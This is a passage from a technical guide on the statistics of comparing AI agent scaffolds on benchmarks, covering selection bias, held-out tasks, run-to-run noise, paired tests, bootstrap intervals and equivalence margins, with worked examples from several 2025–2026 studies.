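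**The base configuration should be given the required format**, which often takes one sentence. In Zeng and colleagues' original grading of SpreadsheetBench, Luna scored 35.3% as supplied and 73.7% with the full improvements, an apparent gain of 38 points. With the rule about values, the base configuration scored 75.2%, which erased that gain. On AIME, the base configuration with its format rule scored 18 points higher than the improved configuration.

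Correct formatting helps someone whose software accepts only bare integers. But they can get most of that benefit from the added sentence, and they have no reason to think the scaffold improves mathematical ability.

### When looking things up is the job

An offline rerun can also hide a real gain. A programmer may want an agent to read current documentation or find a published fix for the same bug, and blocking the web removes that help along with the leaked answers. The offline score may therefore be too low for a buyer whose agents will have web access.

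Access to a source is a problem if the source would not exist for the user's own tasks. Documentation usually would exist, but a published fix for a newly discovered bug would not, and SWE-bench scores are usually meant to indicate how well an agent handles new bugs. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar problem in AssistantBench, where agents are supposed to search the web. In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's reference answer in the published dataset or in a paper. Searching was legitimate, but a real user's question would not have an answer key online.

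Testers can separate the benefit of looking up information from the benefit of finding published answers by adding a third condition, in which the web is open except for pages that contain the benchmark or its solutions. Suppose a base configuration without web tools scores 50%, and the enhanced configuration scores 50% offline, 58% with this filter and 75% with unrestricted access. The 8-point gain is a reasonable estimate of what lookup would add for a user with new problems. The other 17 points probably come from published solutions. Copies of a benchmark can turn up on sites that testers didn't block, so they need to search the logs of the filtered runs the same way they search those of the open runs.

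## Separating the choice of the best configuration from its test

A team that tries several configurations and publishes the best score can report a false gain, even if no answers leaked and the grader is sound. Part of the top score is usually due to luck, and the score alone doesn't show how much.

### The best of ten equal scaffolds

Suppose a team builds ten scaffolds that each solve any task with probability one half, and tries them independently on 50 tasks. Each score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of

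√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071, or about 7 points.

The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best scaffold will typically score about 50 + 1.54 × 7.1 = 61%. The base configuration is just as good, but the team hasn't tuned it and measures it only once, so it scores 50% on average. The winning scaffold therefore appears to add 11 points. The base has at most a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten scaffolds, because each of the eleven configurations is equally likely to score highest.

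If the team now runs the winner on 50 new tasks, the winner will score 50% on average and the gain will disappear. This is regression to the mean again, this time after good luck. The new score is unbiased because the team didn't use it to choose the winner.

The false gain grows with the number of scaffolds tried and shrinks with the number of tasks.

| Equal scaffolds tried | Average best score on 50 tasks | Average best score on 500 tasks |
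|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 54% | 51% |
| 10 | 61% | 53% |
| 100 | 68% | 56% |

Real candidates are rarely all equal, so the winner's lead is usually part skill and part luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard formula for the part that is luck. When the candidates' errors are independent, it reduces to

average overstatement = κ e² / √(s² + e²)

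Here e is the standard deviation of the noise, s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true pass rates, and κ is 1.54 for ten candidates. If s is 5 points and e is 7.1 points, the winner appears to be 13.3 points above the average candidate. About 4.4 of those points are real, so choosing the best scaffold was worthwhile, but the other 8.9 are luck and make its score far too high.

Noisy selection can also hide a real gain. If one of ten scaffolds solves 60% of tasks and the other nine solve 50%, the better one scores highest only about half the time on 50 tasks, but almost 90% of the time on 200. When another scaffold scores highest, a fresh test will correctly show that it adds nothing, and the team may wrongly conclude that none of its scaffolds helps.

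### Winners on leaderboards and in automatic tuning

The same problem affects public leaderboards, where each entry is a model with its scaffold. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified. Two entries shared the lead at 79.2%, a score overstated by an estimated 0.9 points. That is small, but seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller.

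To estimate the overstatement, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples of the tasks and measured how much higher the top entry in each sample scored on that sample than on the full set. They checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking entries on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The top entry's score was off by 2.4 points on average before the correction and 0.7 after it. The correction can only account for entries on the leaderboard, so a developer who tried 20 scaffolds in private and submitted the best one would keep most of that advantage.

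Automatic tuning can produce much larger errors because it often reuses a small set of tasks. In a preregistered study, Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite if it scored higher. The final score on the selection tasks exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out tasks by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. They saw the same problem in GEPA, a published method that rewrites prompts. When GEPA started from an already good prompt and used 16 validation tasks, its own scores rose by 25 points on each of two text-classification tasks, but the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. None of these tasks involved agents, whose more erratic behaviour would probably make the overstatement larger.

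### Can scores identify the better candidate?

Zeng and colleagues, whose audit found that many large gains came from grader shortcuts, also examined how well noisy scores identify improvements. They did 1,030 optimisation runs with seven methods, six models and four benchmarks, and scored each run's result 8 or 16 times on held-out tasks.

In an experiment on choosing between candidates, an agent used each of 100 skills several times on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. Each selection rule used only the first one or two attempts. The remaining attempts provided an independent estimate of which skills were better.

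| Selection rule | Picked the better of two skills | Accepted skills that were worse than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 30.5% ± 14.0 |
| Result of one attempt | 49.7% ± 1.9 | 62.1% ± 42.9 |
| Rule from SkillOpt-Lite, a skill optimiser | 48.6% ± 2.6 | 59.4% ± 46.2 |
| GEPA's rule | 48.6% ± 2.6 | 31.6% ± 14.5 |
| Judge model comparing two attempts | 49.0% ± 2.2 | 57.6% ± 23.3 |

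The ± values are half-widths of 95% intervals. The first column shows clearly that these rules did no better than a coin toss. The figures for false acceptances in the second column are much less certain. The 62% could be anywhere from about 19% to 100%, so it doesn't establish that selecting on one attempt is worse than selecting at random.

This was also a hard test, because one or two attempts at a task provide little evidence about a skill. Real optimisers usually average over more tasks, but the gains they recorded here were still unreliable. Zeng and colleagues rescored the intermediate results of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA runs on the same 18 validation tasks, with eight attempts per task instead of one. The runs had recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the rescored changes ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4.

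Ranking whole methods adds another source of noise, because two runs of the same method can produce different prompts or scaffolds. Zeng and colleagues simulated results tables with one run for each of four methods that rewrite text. The truly best method ranked first 73% of the time on ALFWorld, 67% on SpreadsheetBench, 51% on OfficeQA and 33% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for guessing. Zeng and colleagues also surveyed 171 results from nine papers, in which the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results had an error estimate, and only six were averaged over more than one optimisation run.

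Zeng and colleagues argue that the optimisers do sometimes propose something better. Their evidence is another pool of 100 skills, which an agent tried 16 times on each of ten new tasks. The agent succeeded in 49.2% of attempts with the average skill and 57.5% with the best one. This is weak evidence, because with 160 attempts per skill, the best of 100 could lead by about that much through luck alone.

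Their other analysis deals with this problem by comparing the real pool with simulated pools of identical skills. If every task could use its own best skill, the estimated success rate would be 61.8% in the real pool and 58.4% in the simulated ones. The 3.4-point difference suggests that some skills really were better, at least for particular tasks. It ranged from 2.2 to 6.4 points across the values they tried for one setting in the statistical model, and the lowest was not clearly distinguishable from zero. Better skills probably exist, but the improvements are small enough for ordinary scoring to miss.

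Scoring candidates more carefully seems to improve the choice. When Zeng and colleagues averaged 16 validation attempts per candidate, the mean final test score over 16 optimisation runs was 64.4%, compared with 61.4% when they used one attempt. With single attempts, a mediocre candidate sometimes got a very high score by luck, and later candidates could not beat it.

### A scaffold built and scored on the same tasks

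Repeated attempts remove lucky passes, but they don't reveal whether a scaffold suits only the tasks its makers used to build it. The comparison of seven scaffolds by Zheng and colleagues included one with this problem. They used Meta-Harness, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites a scaffold's code, to improve a scaffold called GenericAgent. The pass rate on their 350 tasks rose with all three models they tested:

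| Model | GenericAgent | After Meta-Harness | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 65.7% | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 45.1% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 74.9% | 3.4 |

Meta-Harness had received feedback from the same 350 tasks while it rewrote the scaffold. Zheng and colleagues followed the original Meta-Harness paper in this and warn that the gains are not evidence of superiority in a fair comparison. Each score is an average of three runs, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain all three gains. It is unknown how much of the gains would carry over to tasks outside those 350.

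Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested automatically rewritten scaffolds on held-out tasks in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the improvements generalised poorly, and rewriting the scaffold did no better than simple ways of spending a comparable budget on the original agent. But when the aim was to fit a scaffold to one particular task, rewriting beat a search baseline at matched budgets, by 80% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on a set of games. Fitting a scaffold closely to a task is useful if the user cares about that task.

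### Opposite results in two groups of tasks

Researchers can also make a selection after the experiment, when they decide which groups of tasks to compare. In one well-documented case, Arjmandi compared a vendor's own agent software with deepagents on two models, with two attempts per configuration at each of 80 private tasks. Of these tasks, 61 came from three codebases belonging to one organisation, and 19 were programming-contest problems published after the models' training data ended.

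| Model and tasks | Vendor's software | deepagents | Difference, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| Opus 4.8, 61 codebase tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| Opus 4.8, 19 contest tasks | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |
| GPT-5.5, all 80 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |
| GPT-5.5, 61 codebase tasks | 41.8% | 40.2% | +1.6 | −5.7 to +9.0 |
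| GPT-5.5, 19 contest tasks | 100% | 100% | 0 | none |

Neither model shows an average advantage for either scaffold, although the intervals are wide enough to include an advantage of several points. For Opus, the average combines two opposite results: 61/80 × (−9.0) + 19/80 × 23.7 ≈ −1.25. If the pattern is real, a team that maintains a large codebase should prefer deepagents with this model, and a team with short, self-contained problems should prefer Anthropic's software.

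The 80 tasks are not a random sample of work either. Arjmandi first ran the two vendors' configurations once on 256 tasks, kept all 24 on which they disagreed, and added 28 that both had passed and 28 that both had failed. Disagreements make up 30% of the final set, up from 9% of the original 256. The main results come from fresh attempts, so they don't reuse chance outcomes from the screening run.

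The evidence for the pattern seems fairly strong. When Arjmandi shuffled the "codebase" and "contest" labels among the tasks many times, a contrast as large as the real one had a probability of 0.003. Anthropic's software also trailed in each of the three codebases. But the contest result rests on 32 passes against 23, out of 38 attempts each, and the GPT-5.5 results don't help check it because both scaffolds solved every contest problem.

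The bigger problem is that Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results. Arjmandi wrote in the original plan only that an advantage might be concentrated in some type of task. There is no way to know how many other splits were considered. Three codebases and a contest set can form two groups in seven ways, and multiplying 0.003 by seven gives about 0.02, which is still low. But a researcher could also have split the tasks by difficulty, length or programming language, so the right multiplier is unknown. Arjmandi's own correction also depends on which tests are counted. The adjusted value is 0.013 with four main tests and was 0.10 in an earlier version with seven. The pattern seems worth following up, but it is not yet a good reason to choose a scaffold.

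A confirming study would name the two groups and the predicted directions before any run. Arjmandi recommends more contest tasks and three attempts per configuration. The tasks should also be new, because rerunning the same 19 problems would repeat whatever was unusual about them. The main test should be the difference between the two groups' effects, and the contest problems should be hard enough that neither scaffold solves them all.

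The cost comparison for Opus is also unsettled. At list prices, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's software, but 58 runs on the Anthropic account have no usage record. The true ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which scaffold the missing spending belongs to. For GPT-5.5, where records were nearly complete, deepagents cost about 1.2 times as much.

### Held-out tasks

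The most direct remedy is to divide the tasks before tuning begins. The team uses training tasks to find ideas, validation tasks to choose among configurations, and held-out test tasks only to score the chosen configuration and the base configuration.

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) enforces this separation in software. A coding agent tries to improve another agent, using at most eight full evaluations. The system selects the best version by its validation score and runs only the starting and final versions on the test set. The coding agent can't open the test set, which is safer than telling it not to look.

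If a team sees a disappointing test score, changes the scaffold and tests again, it has used the test set as a second validation set and needs new tasks for an unbiased score. Splitting tasks at random may not be enough, because tasks from one repository often resemble one another. A team that wants to know how a scaffold handles unfamiliar projects should hold out whole repositories.

A small held-out set corrects the bias but leaves individual estimates noisy. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused tasks removed the average overstatement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Confirming each improvement on separate tasks doesn't necessarily produce a better configuration either. When they chose each rewrite on half of the selection tasks and kept it only if it won on the other half, the runs ended 1.6 points below runs that kept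 every apparent improvement, though the difference was not significant.

When tasks are too scarce to set many aside, nested validation is an alternative:

1. Divide the tasks into, say, five groups.
2. Set one group aside, and do all the tuning and choosing on the other four.
3. Score the chosen configuration on the group set aside.
4. Repeat this for every group and average the five scores.

In the example of ten equal scaffolds, the team would choose a scaffold on 40 tasks and test it on the other 10. It would do this five times, with a different 10 test tasks each time, so that no task influences the choice it helps to test. The average score would be near 50%. The team may choose different scaffolds in different rounds, so the average measures the whole procedure of tuning and choosing, not one finished product. The method works properly only when software does the tuning, since a person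 can't forget the tasks from an earlier round.

### Equal tuning effort for the base

Testing on held-out tasks keeps a lucky selection from inflating the result, but it doesn't make an untuned base a fair reference. Suppose that trying ten versions of the instructions and keeping the best really raises any configuration from 50% to 54%, and that a new scaffold adds nothing. A team that tunes the instructions only for the scaffold will find a 4-point gain on held-out tasks. The gain is real, but it comes from the tuning, which would have raised the base's score too.

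The base should therefore get as many versions as the enhanced configuration, the same validation tasks, and the same number of attempts at each task. The earlier comparison of a planner, executor and critic with a lone executor did this by giving both sides the same number of model calls to search for prompts. Human effort is harder to equalise. People who spend a month reading a new scaffold's logs will fix the kinds of faults they would miss in an afternoon with the base, so the report should also give the hours spent on each configuration.

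An untuned base is still the right reference for a buyer who uses it without tuning and wants to know how switching would change their results, but not for a claim that the scaffold's design is better.

### Counting everything that was tried

If a team tests ten useless scaffolds on separate data, each at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears to help is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for multiple comparisons, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each scaffold would need a p-value below 0.005. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Arjmandi used, limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

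These corrections reduce false claims, but they don't lower the winner's score. A scaffold that passes a strict threshold may well have a real effect, but several points of its measured lead may still be due to luck, so it needs a fresh test.

Any correction also requires an accurate count of everything that was tried, so this count should be disclosed. If readers learn that a scaffold scored 61% on 50 tasks and was the best of ten, they can see that ten scaffolds no better than 50% would produce such a top score by luck. If they don't know about the other nine, the 61% looks like progress. The count should include abandoned prompts, changed settings, reruns, and groupings of tasks that showed no effect. Few people remember all of these afterwards, so it is better to record them automatically. The system built by Ursekar and colleagues saves a version after every edit and stores the result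 of every evaluation in a database.

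## Choosing the number of tasks and reruns

A comparison free of every bias described so far can still come out wrong by chance. The tester has to decide how many tasks to use, how many times to run each one, and how large a difference must be to count. These decisions depend on two kinds of noise, and reruns reduce only one of them.

### Noise from tasks and noise from runs

Chance affects the results through the choice of tasks (task noise) and through variation in the agent's behaviour between runs (run noise). If an enhancement helps on some tasks and hurts on others, a different sample of tasks would give a different average. Rerunning the same tasks averages out run noise, but reducing task noise requires more tasks.

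Suppose both configurations attempt the same n tasks m times each. The variance of the measured difference is

V / n + W / (n × m)

V is the variance across tasks of the enhancement's true effect, p₁(x) − p₀(x). W is the share of tasks whose result changes between two identical runs, averaged over the two configurations. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error.

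In the table, the true effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, and 13% of tasks flip on a rerun.

| Tasks | Runs per configuration | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 6.1 points |
| 45 | 10 | 3.4 points |
| 45 | Unlimited | 3.0 points |
| 450 | 1 | 1.9 points |

Running 45 tasks ten times costs about as much as running 450 tasks once, but leaves nearly twice the error. Adding new tasks is therefore better than rerunning old ones as long as new tasks are available, although a tester needs at least one rerun to measure W.

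Task noise doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the tasks at hand. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are all public. Another example is a company with 45 fixed overnight jobs. But most benchmarks stand in for other tasks that users will bring later.

### Why three attempts are not three tasks

A configuration tends to get the same result on all three attempts at an easy or impossible task, so the second and third attempts add less information than two new tasks would.

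*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which an unchanged coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks four times. Across all eight attempts, the agent always failed 83 tasks and always passed 10, so only 35 had mixed results. It passed 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other.

The textbook formula treats the 512 attempts in a session as independent and gives a standard error of 1.75 points for the pass rate. If the same 128 tasks were rerun, the pass rate would vary less than this, with a standard deviation of 1.01 points, estimated from the variation within tasks. For a claim about similar tasks in general, the same figures imply a larger standard error of about 3 points, because most of the variation lies between tasks.

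*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks, called the intraclass correlation, or ρ. With m attempts at each of n tasks, the attempts are worth about

n × m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. In the 128-task data, ρ is about two-thirds. At that value, three attempts at each of 15 tasks are worth about 19 tasks, not 45. In a paired comparison, the relevant ρ is that of the task-by-task differences, which is usually lower, but the attempts still aren't independent.

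The standard remedy is to average the attempts at each task and analyse one number per task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a case with five tasks scored from 0 to 1. In a single run, one configuration led by 0.054 on average, and one task with a lead of 0.300 accounted for all of it. After three runs per configuration, the lead on that task was zero and the average lead was 0.0035. That average divided by its standard error was 2.41, below the 2.78 needed for significance at the 5% level with five observations. An analyst who counted 15 observations would have needed only 2.14 and could have declared a gain.

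*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 identical runs for each pairing it tested, all on a single task. This design shows in detail how much results vary between runs on that task, but it gives no information about other tasks.

### Pairing and McNemar's test

Because both configurations find the same tasks hard, their scores tend to rise and fall together when the sample of tasks changes. Comparing them task by task removes this shared variation. In symbols, if x and y are the two sides' results on a task, the variance of the average difference is

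[ Var(x) + Var(y) − 2 Cov(x, y) ] / n

An unpaired analysis leaves out the last term. In Wang's analysis of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for significance if the analyst compares only their overall scores, and by 8 points in a paired analysis. If the paired analysis also averages many answers per problem, typical pairs of models need to differ by only 2 to 4 points.

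When each configuration has one pass or fail result per task, the usual paired test is McNemar's. It uses only the tasks that one configuration passes and the other fails. If the configurations are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

Suppose a base and an enhanced configuration attempt the same 45 tasks and their results differ on six. If all six differences favour the enhanced configuration, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, where the factor of 2 allows for a split in either direction. If five favour it and one does not, seven of the 64 possible sequences favour it at least that strongly, so the p-value is 2 × 7/64 = 0.22.

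| Split of the six flips | Difference on 45 tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | 13.3 points | 0.031 |
| 5 to 1 | 8.9 points | 0.22 |
| 4 to 2 | 4.4 points | 0.69 |

A different outcome on one task can turn a significant result into a nonsignificant one. If the configurations disagree on five or fewer tasks, no split can reach the 5% level, since even 5 to 0 gives a p-value of 0.0625. The 39 tasks on which they agree don't affect the p-value.

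A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and testers commonly aim for 80%. Liu and Han calculated the power of McNemar's test when 14% of results differ, the rate they saw in their first round of scaffold swaps. With 45 tasks, a difference of 12.9 points has a 50% chance of reaching significance. No difference, however large, has more than a 62% chance, because often too few results differ. Reaching 80% takes at least 55 tasks, even if every differing result favors the same configuration. With 447 tasks, the test detects a difference of 5.2 points 80% of the time.

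For a first estimate of the number of tasks, with f for the share of results that differ and d for the difference sought,

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² f / d²

At f = 13%, this approximation gives about 100 tasks to detect a 10-point difference, 400 for 5 points and 2,500 for 2 points. The exact test requires somewhat more.

### How many runs to detect a small gain

A team that can't get more tasks can still ask whether two configurations differ on the tasks it has. The only uncertainty then comes from run noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this noise by running 12 configurations, which combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all.

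The gap between a configuration's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. A reported gain of 2 or 3 points from single runs could therefore be noise.

The required number of runs follows in three steps. Let s be the standard deviation between runs and d the difference sought.

1. The average of N runs has a standard error of s/√N, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of s√(2/N).
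2. To keep false alarms at 5%, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 of those standard errors.
3. To have an 80% chance of clearing that threshold, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it.

Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for N gives the runs needed per configuration:

N = 2 [ (1.96 + 0.84) s / d ]²

With s = 1.5 and d = 2, N is 8.8, so each configuration needs about 9 runs. For a 1-point difference, each needs 36, because halving the difference quadruples N.

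| Difference sought | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

These are runs per configuration, so detecting 1 point at the median noise level takes 2 × 36 × 500 = 36,000 attempts. The smallest entries are too low, because the formula assumes that the tester already knows s, and one or two runs aren't enough to estimate it.

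The formula also treats the benchmark's 500 tasks as fixed. Thirty-six runs can show that one configuration is a point better on SWE-bench Verified, but may not show whether it is better on other repository tasks. If the true effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error from sampling only 500 tasks is 0.9 points, however many times the team reruns them. A gain of exactly 1 point on the benchmark would then be compatible with anything from a 0.8-point loss to a 2.8-point gain on similar tasks.

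Runs still vary at temperature zero, where the model should always choose its most likely next token, because the hardware and software that serve the model introduce small differences. In the study, the standard deviations at this setting were 1.0 to 1.8 points. On one task, two runs of the same model at temperature zero produced identical text for 93 tokens. Then the first run began "Let me search" and the second "Let me check". Their first commands differed, and only the second run solved the task. Lowering the temperature can also change the model's average score. One model in the study averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same scaffold.

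### Estimating the noise

Every calculation so far needs a noise estimate from the tester's own setup. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, ran each baseline three times to set a noise floor for pass rate and cost before crediting any change. Most published comparisons don't do even that, but three runs give only a very rough standard deviation. The true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

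The task-level results of the same runs give a steadier figure, as Wang points out. If tasks pass or fail independently of one another and a share f of them flips on a rerun, then

s ≈ √( f / 2n )

With a 13% flip rate and 445 tasks, s is about 1.2 points, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 6 runs per configuration. This estimate of s will be too low if something affects a whole run at once, such as slow service from the provider, so the tester should also check it against the spread of total scores across runs.

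Total scores can hide how much an agent's results on individual tasks vary between runs. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use tasks, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two identical runs on 278 tasks. Yet 17.3% of the tasks had different outcomes, with about 24 passing only in the first run and about 24 only in the second. Anyone who inspected the tasks gained in the second run could have mistaken this variation for an improvement and tried to explain it.

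### Intervals and equivalence bounds

A confidence interval shows how large the effect could be, which a p-value doesn't. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the study, would produce a range containing the true value 95% of the time. A gain of 3 points with an interval from 1 to 5 is a real but modest improvement. If the interval runs from −6 to 12, the same gain provides very little information about the effect.

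One way to get the interval is to bootstrap by task, which imitates drawing a new benchmark from the old one:

1. Average each configuration's attempts at each task, and subtract to get one difference per task.
2. Draw n tasks at random from the n tasks, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the differences over the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

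The bootstrap has to resample whole tasks, keeping all of each task's attempts under both configurations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions, because rewordings of one question tend to get similar answers. Drawing attempts or rewordings separately would make the interval too narrow. The interval also tends to be too narrow when there are very few tasks, because the bootstrap can only resample the tasks it has.

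To claim that two configurations perform about equally well, a tester needs an equivalence bound, a margin fixed in advance within which a difference is too small to matter. The usual rule declares equivalence if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. (It uses 90% because the rule amounts to two one-sided tests at 5%, one against each end of the margin.) With a margin of 3 points either way:

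| 90% interval for the gain | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1 to +2 | Equivalent within the margin |
| +0.5 to +2.5 | A real gain, but too small to matter |
| −4 to +6 | Undecided |
| +4 to +9 | A gain large enough to matter |

The margin should be the smallest gain that would change the decision. If a scaffold costs twice as much and its buyer would want at least 5 more points in return, the margin is 5. Setting it before the run prevents the result from influencing what counts as small. The *Calibrated Instrument* study fixes its bounds this way and adds a null test that compares two samples from the same model. If a method finds a difference between those samples, it is unreliable.

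Showing that two configurations are equivalent can take many tasks. Suppose that their true success rates are equal, each runs once per task, and on 13% of tasks one passes and the other fails. An 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 percentage points then requires about 445 tasks. Narrowing the margin to 2 points raises this to about 2,800 tasks, more than five times the size of SWE-bench Verified.

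### What a scaffold changes compared with a rerun

Liu and Han's study is the most thorough use of these methods on real scaffolds. Its main idea is to compare every change of scaffold with a rerun of the same scaffold. If replacing mini-SWE-agent with Claude Code flips 6 tasks, that number means little without knowing how many tasks flip when nothing changes.

The study ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode: two Qwen models, two DeepSeek models, GLM-5.3-Flash, HY4-Preview and Claude Opus 5.5. All seven attempted the 45 hardest usable SWE-bench Verified tasks, which people would need more than an hour to fix. Four also attempted the other 447, of which about 445 gave scores. Every model had at least one rerun. The agents worked offline so that they couldn't look up the published fixes.

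On the 45 hard tasks, the median rerun flipped 13% of results, and so did the median change of scaffold. Changing the model flipped 26%. The choice of files that the agents edited showed a similar pattern. On a scale where 1 means that two attempts changed the same files, similarity was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 for scaffold changes and 0.74 for model changes.

The scaffolds also didn't seem to differ in which tasks they reliably solved. The two Qwen models ran twice on the hard tasks in every scaffold, and in 12 cases exactly one of a pair of scaffolds solved a task in each run. It was the same scaffold both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7. This is about what chance would produce, though 12 cases could be too few to reveal a moderate tendency.

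The equal flip rates are weaker evidence than they look. In the notation used earlier,

flip rate for a change of scaffold = average rerun flip rate + average over tasks of [ p₁(x) − p₀(x) ]²

If a scaffold raised the chance of success by 5 points on every task, the last term would be 0.05², which adds a quarter of a percentage point to the flip rate. That is too small to detect with 45 tasks, each worth 2.2 points. The matching flip rates are evidence against scaffolds causing large gains and losses on particular tasks, but evidence about small average gains has to come from the intervals for the larger task set.

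The table gives the differences in pass rate, in points, with 90% intervals. A positive number favours the scaffold named first.

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
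| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

Eight of the twelve intervals lie within 5 points of zero, and two of those lie within 2. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code leads mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2. These two scaffolds, which send the most and the least text with each step, are therefore equivalent within 2 points on average, though not necessarily for any one model.

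Liu and Han began with a 10-point margin and tightened it to 5 points after running the larger task set, to match the difference that set could detect. This change matters little here because they report the intervals, so readers can apply their own margin.

Some pairings of model and scaffold did show large differences. OpenCode did worse with Qwen3.8-27B, as discussed earlier in connection with its output cap. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode passed 27 of the hard tasks in both runs while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, a lead of 14 points (90% interval 7 to 23). The lead with the same model was under 2 points on the larger task set. The 14-point lead is also the largest of 21 differences on the hard tasks, so it is probably too high, although both runs showed a similar lead.

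Other gaps disappeared or lost statistical significance with a second run. In the first run with HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent passed 26 hard tasks and OpenCode passed 21, an apparent 11-point advantage. In the second, each of the three scaffolds passed 24. The 3.4-point gap between mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode in one DeepSeek run, mentioned near the start, had a p-value of 0.008 on its own. Pooling both runs and correcting for comparisons among the three pairs of scaffolds raised the p-value to 0.16.

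DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also ran twice in every scaffold on two other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, all differences were within 2 points. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

Cost differed more between scaffolds than pass rate did. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks and for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash. Cost depends on the fixed instructions sent with each step, how much of the conversation the scaffold keeps, and how many steps the model takes. A scaffold with short instructions isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent had the shortest instructions of the three scaffolds but used the most tokens, and it took 141 steps per task compared with 104 for Claude Code.

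The results suggest that the choice of scaffold usually changes the pass rate by less than 5 points, at least for these three mature products on coding tasks, with exceptions that depend on the model. Most pairings on the larger set had only one run, so gains of 2 or 3 points for particular models remain possible.

### When fifteen tasks show nothing

A small study can miss even a very large effect. In one comparison, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* ran three models on 15 of tau-bench's retail tasks, in which an agent serves simulated shop customers. Each model attempted each task once in each of the four scaffolds supplied with the benchmark. The table compares two of these scaffolds, Tool Calling and ReAct. For all three models, ReAct had the lowest score.

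| Model | Tool Calling | ReAct | Tasks won by Tool Calling and by ReAct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.3% | 53.3% | 4 and 1 | 0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.7% | 46.7% | 5 and 2 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 40.0% | 6 and 2 | 0.29 |

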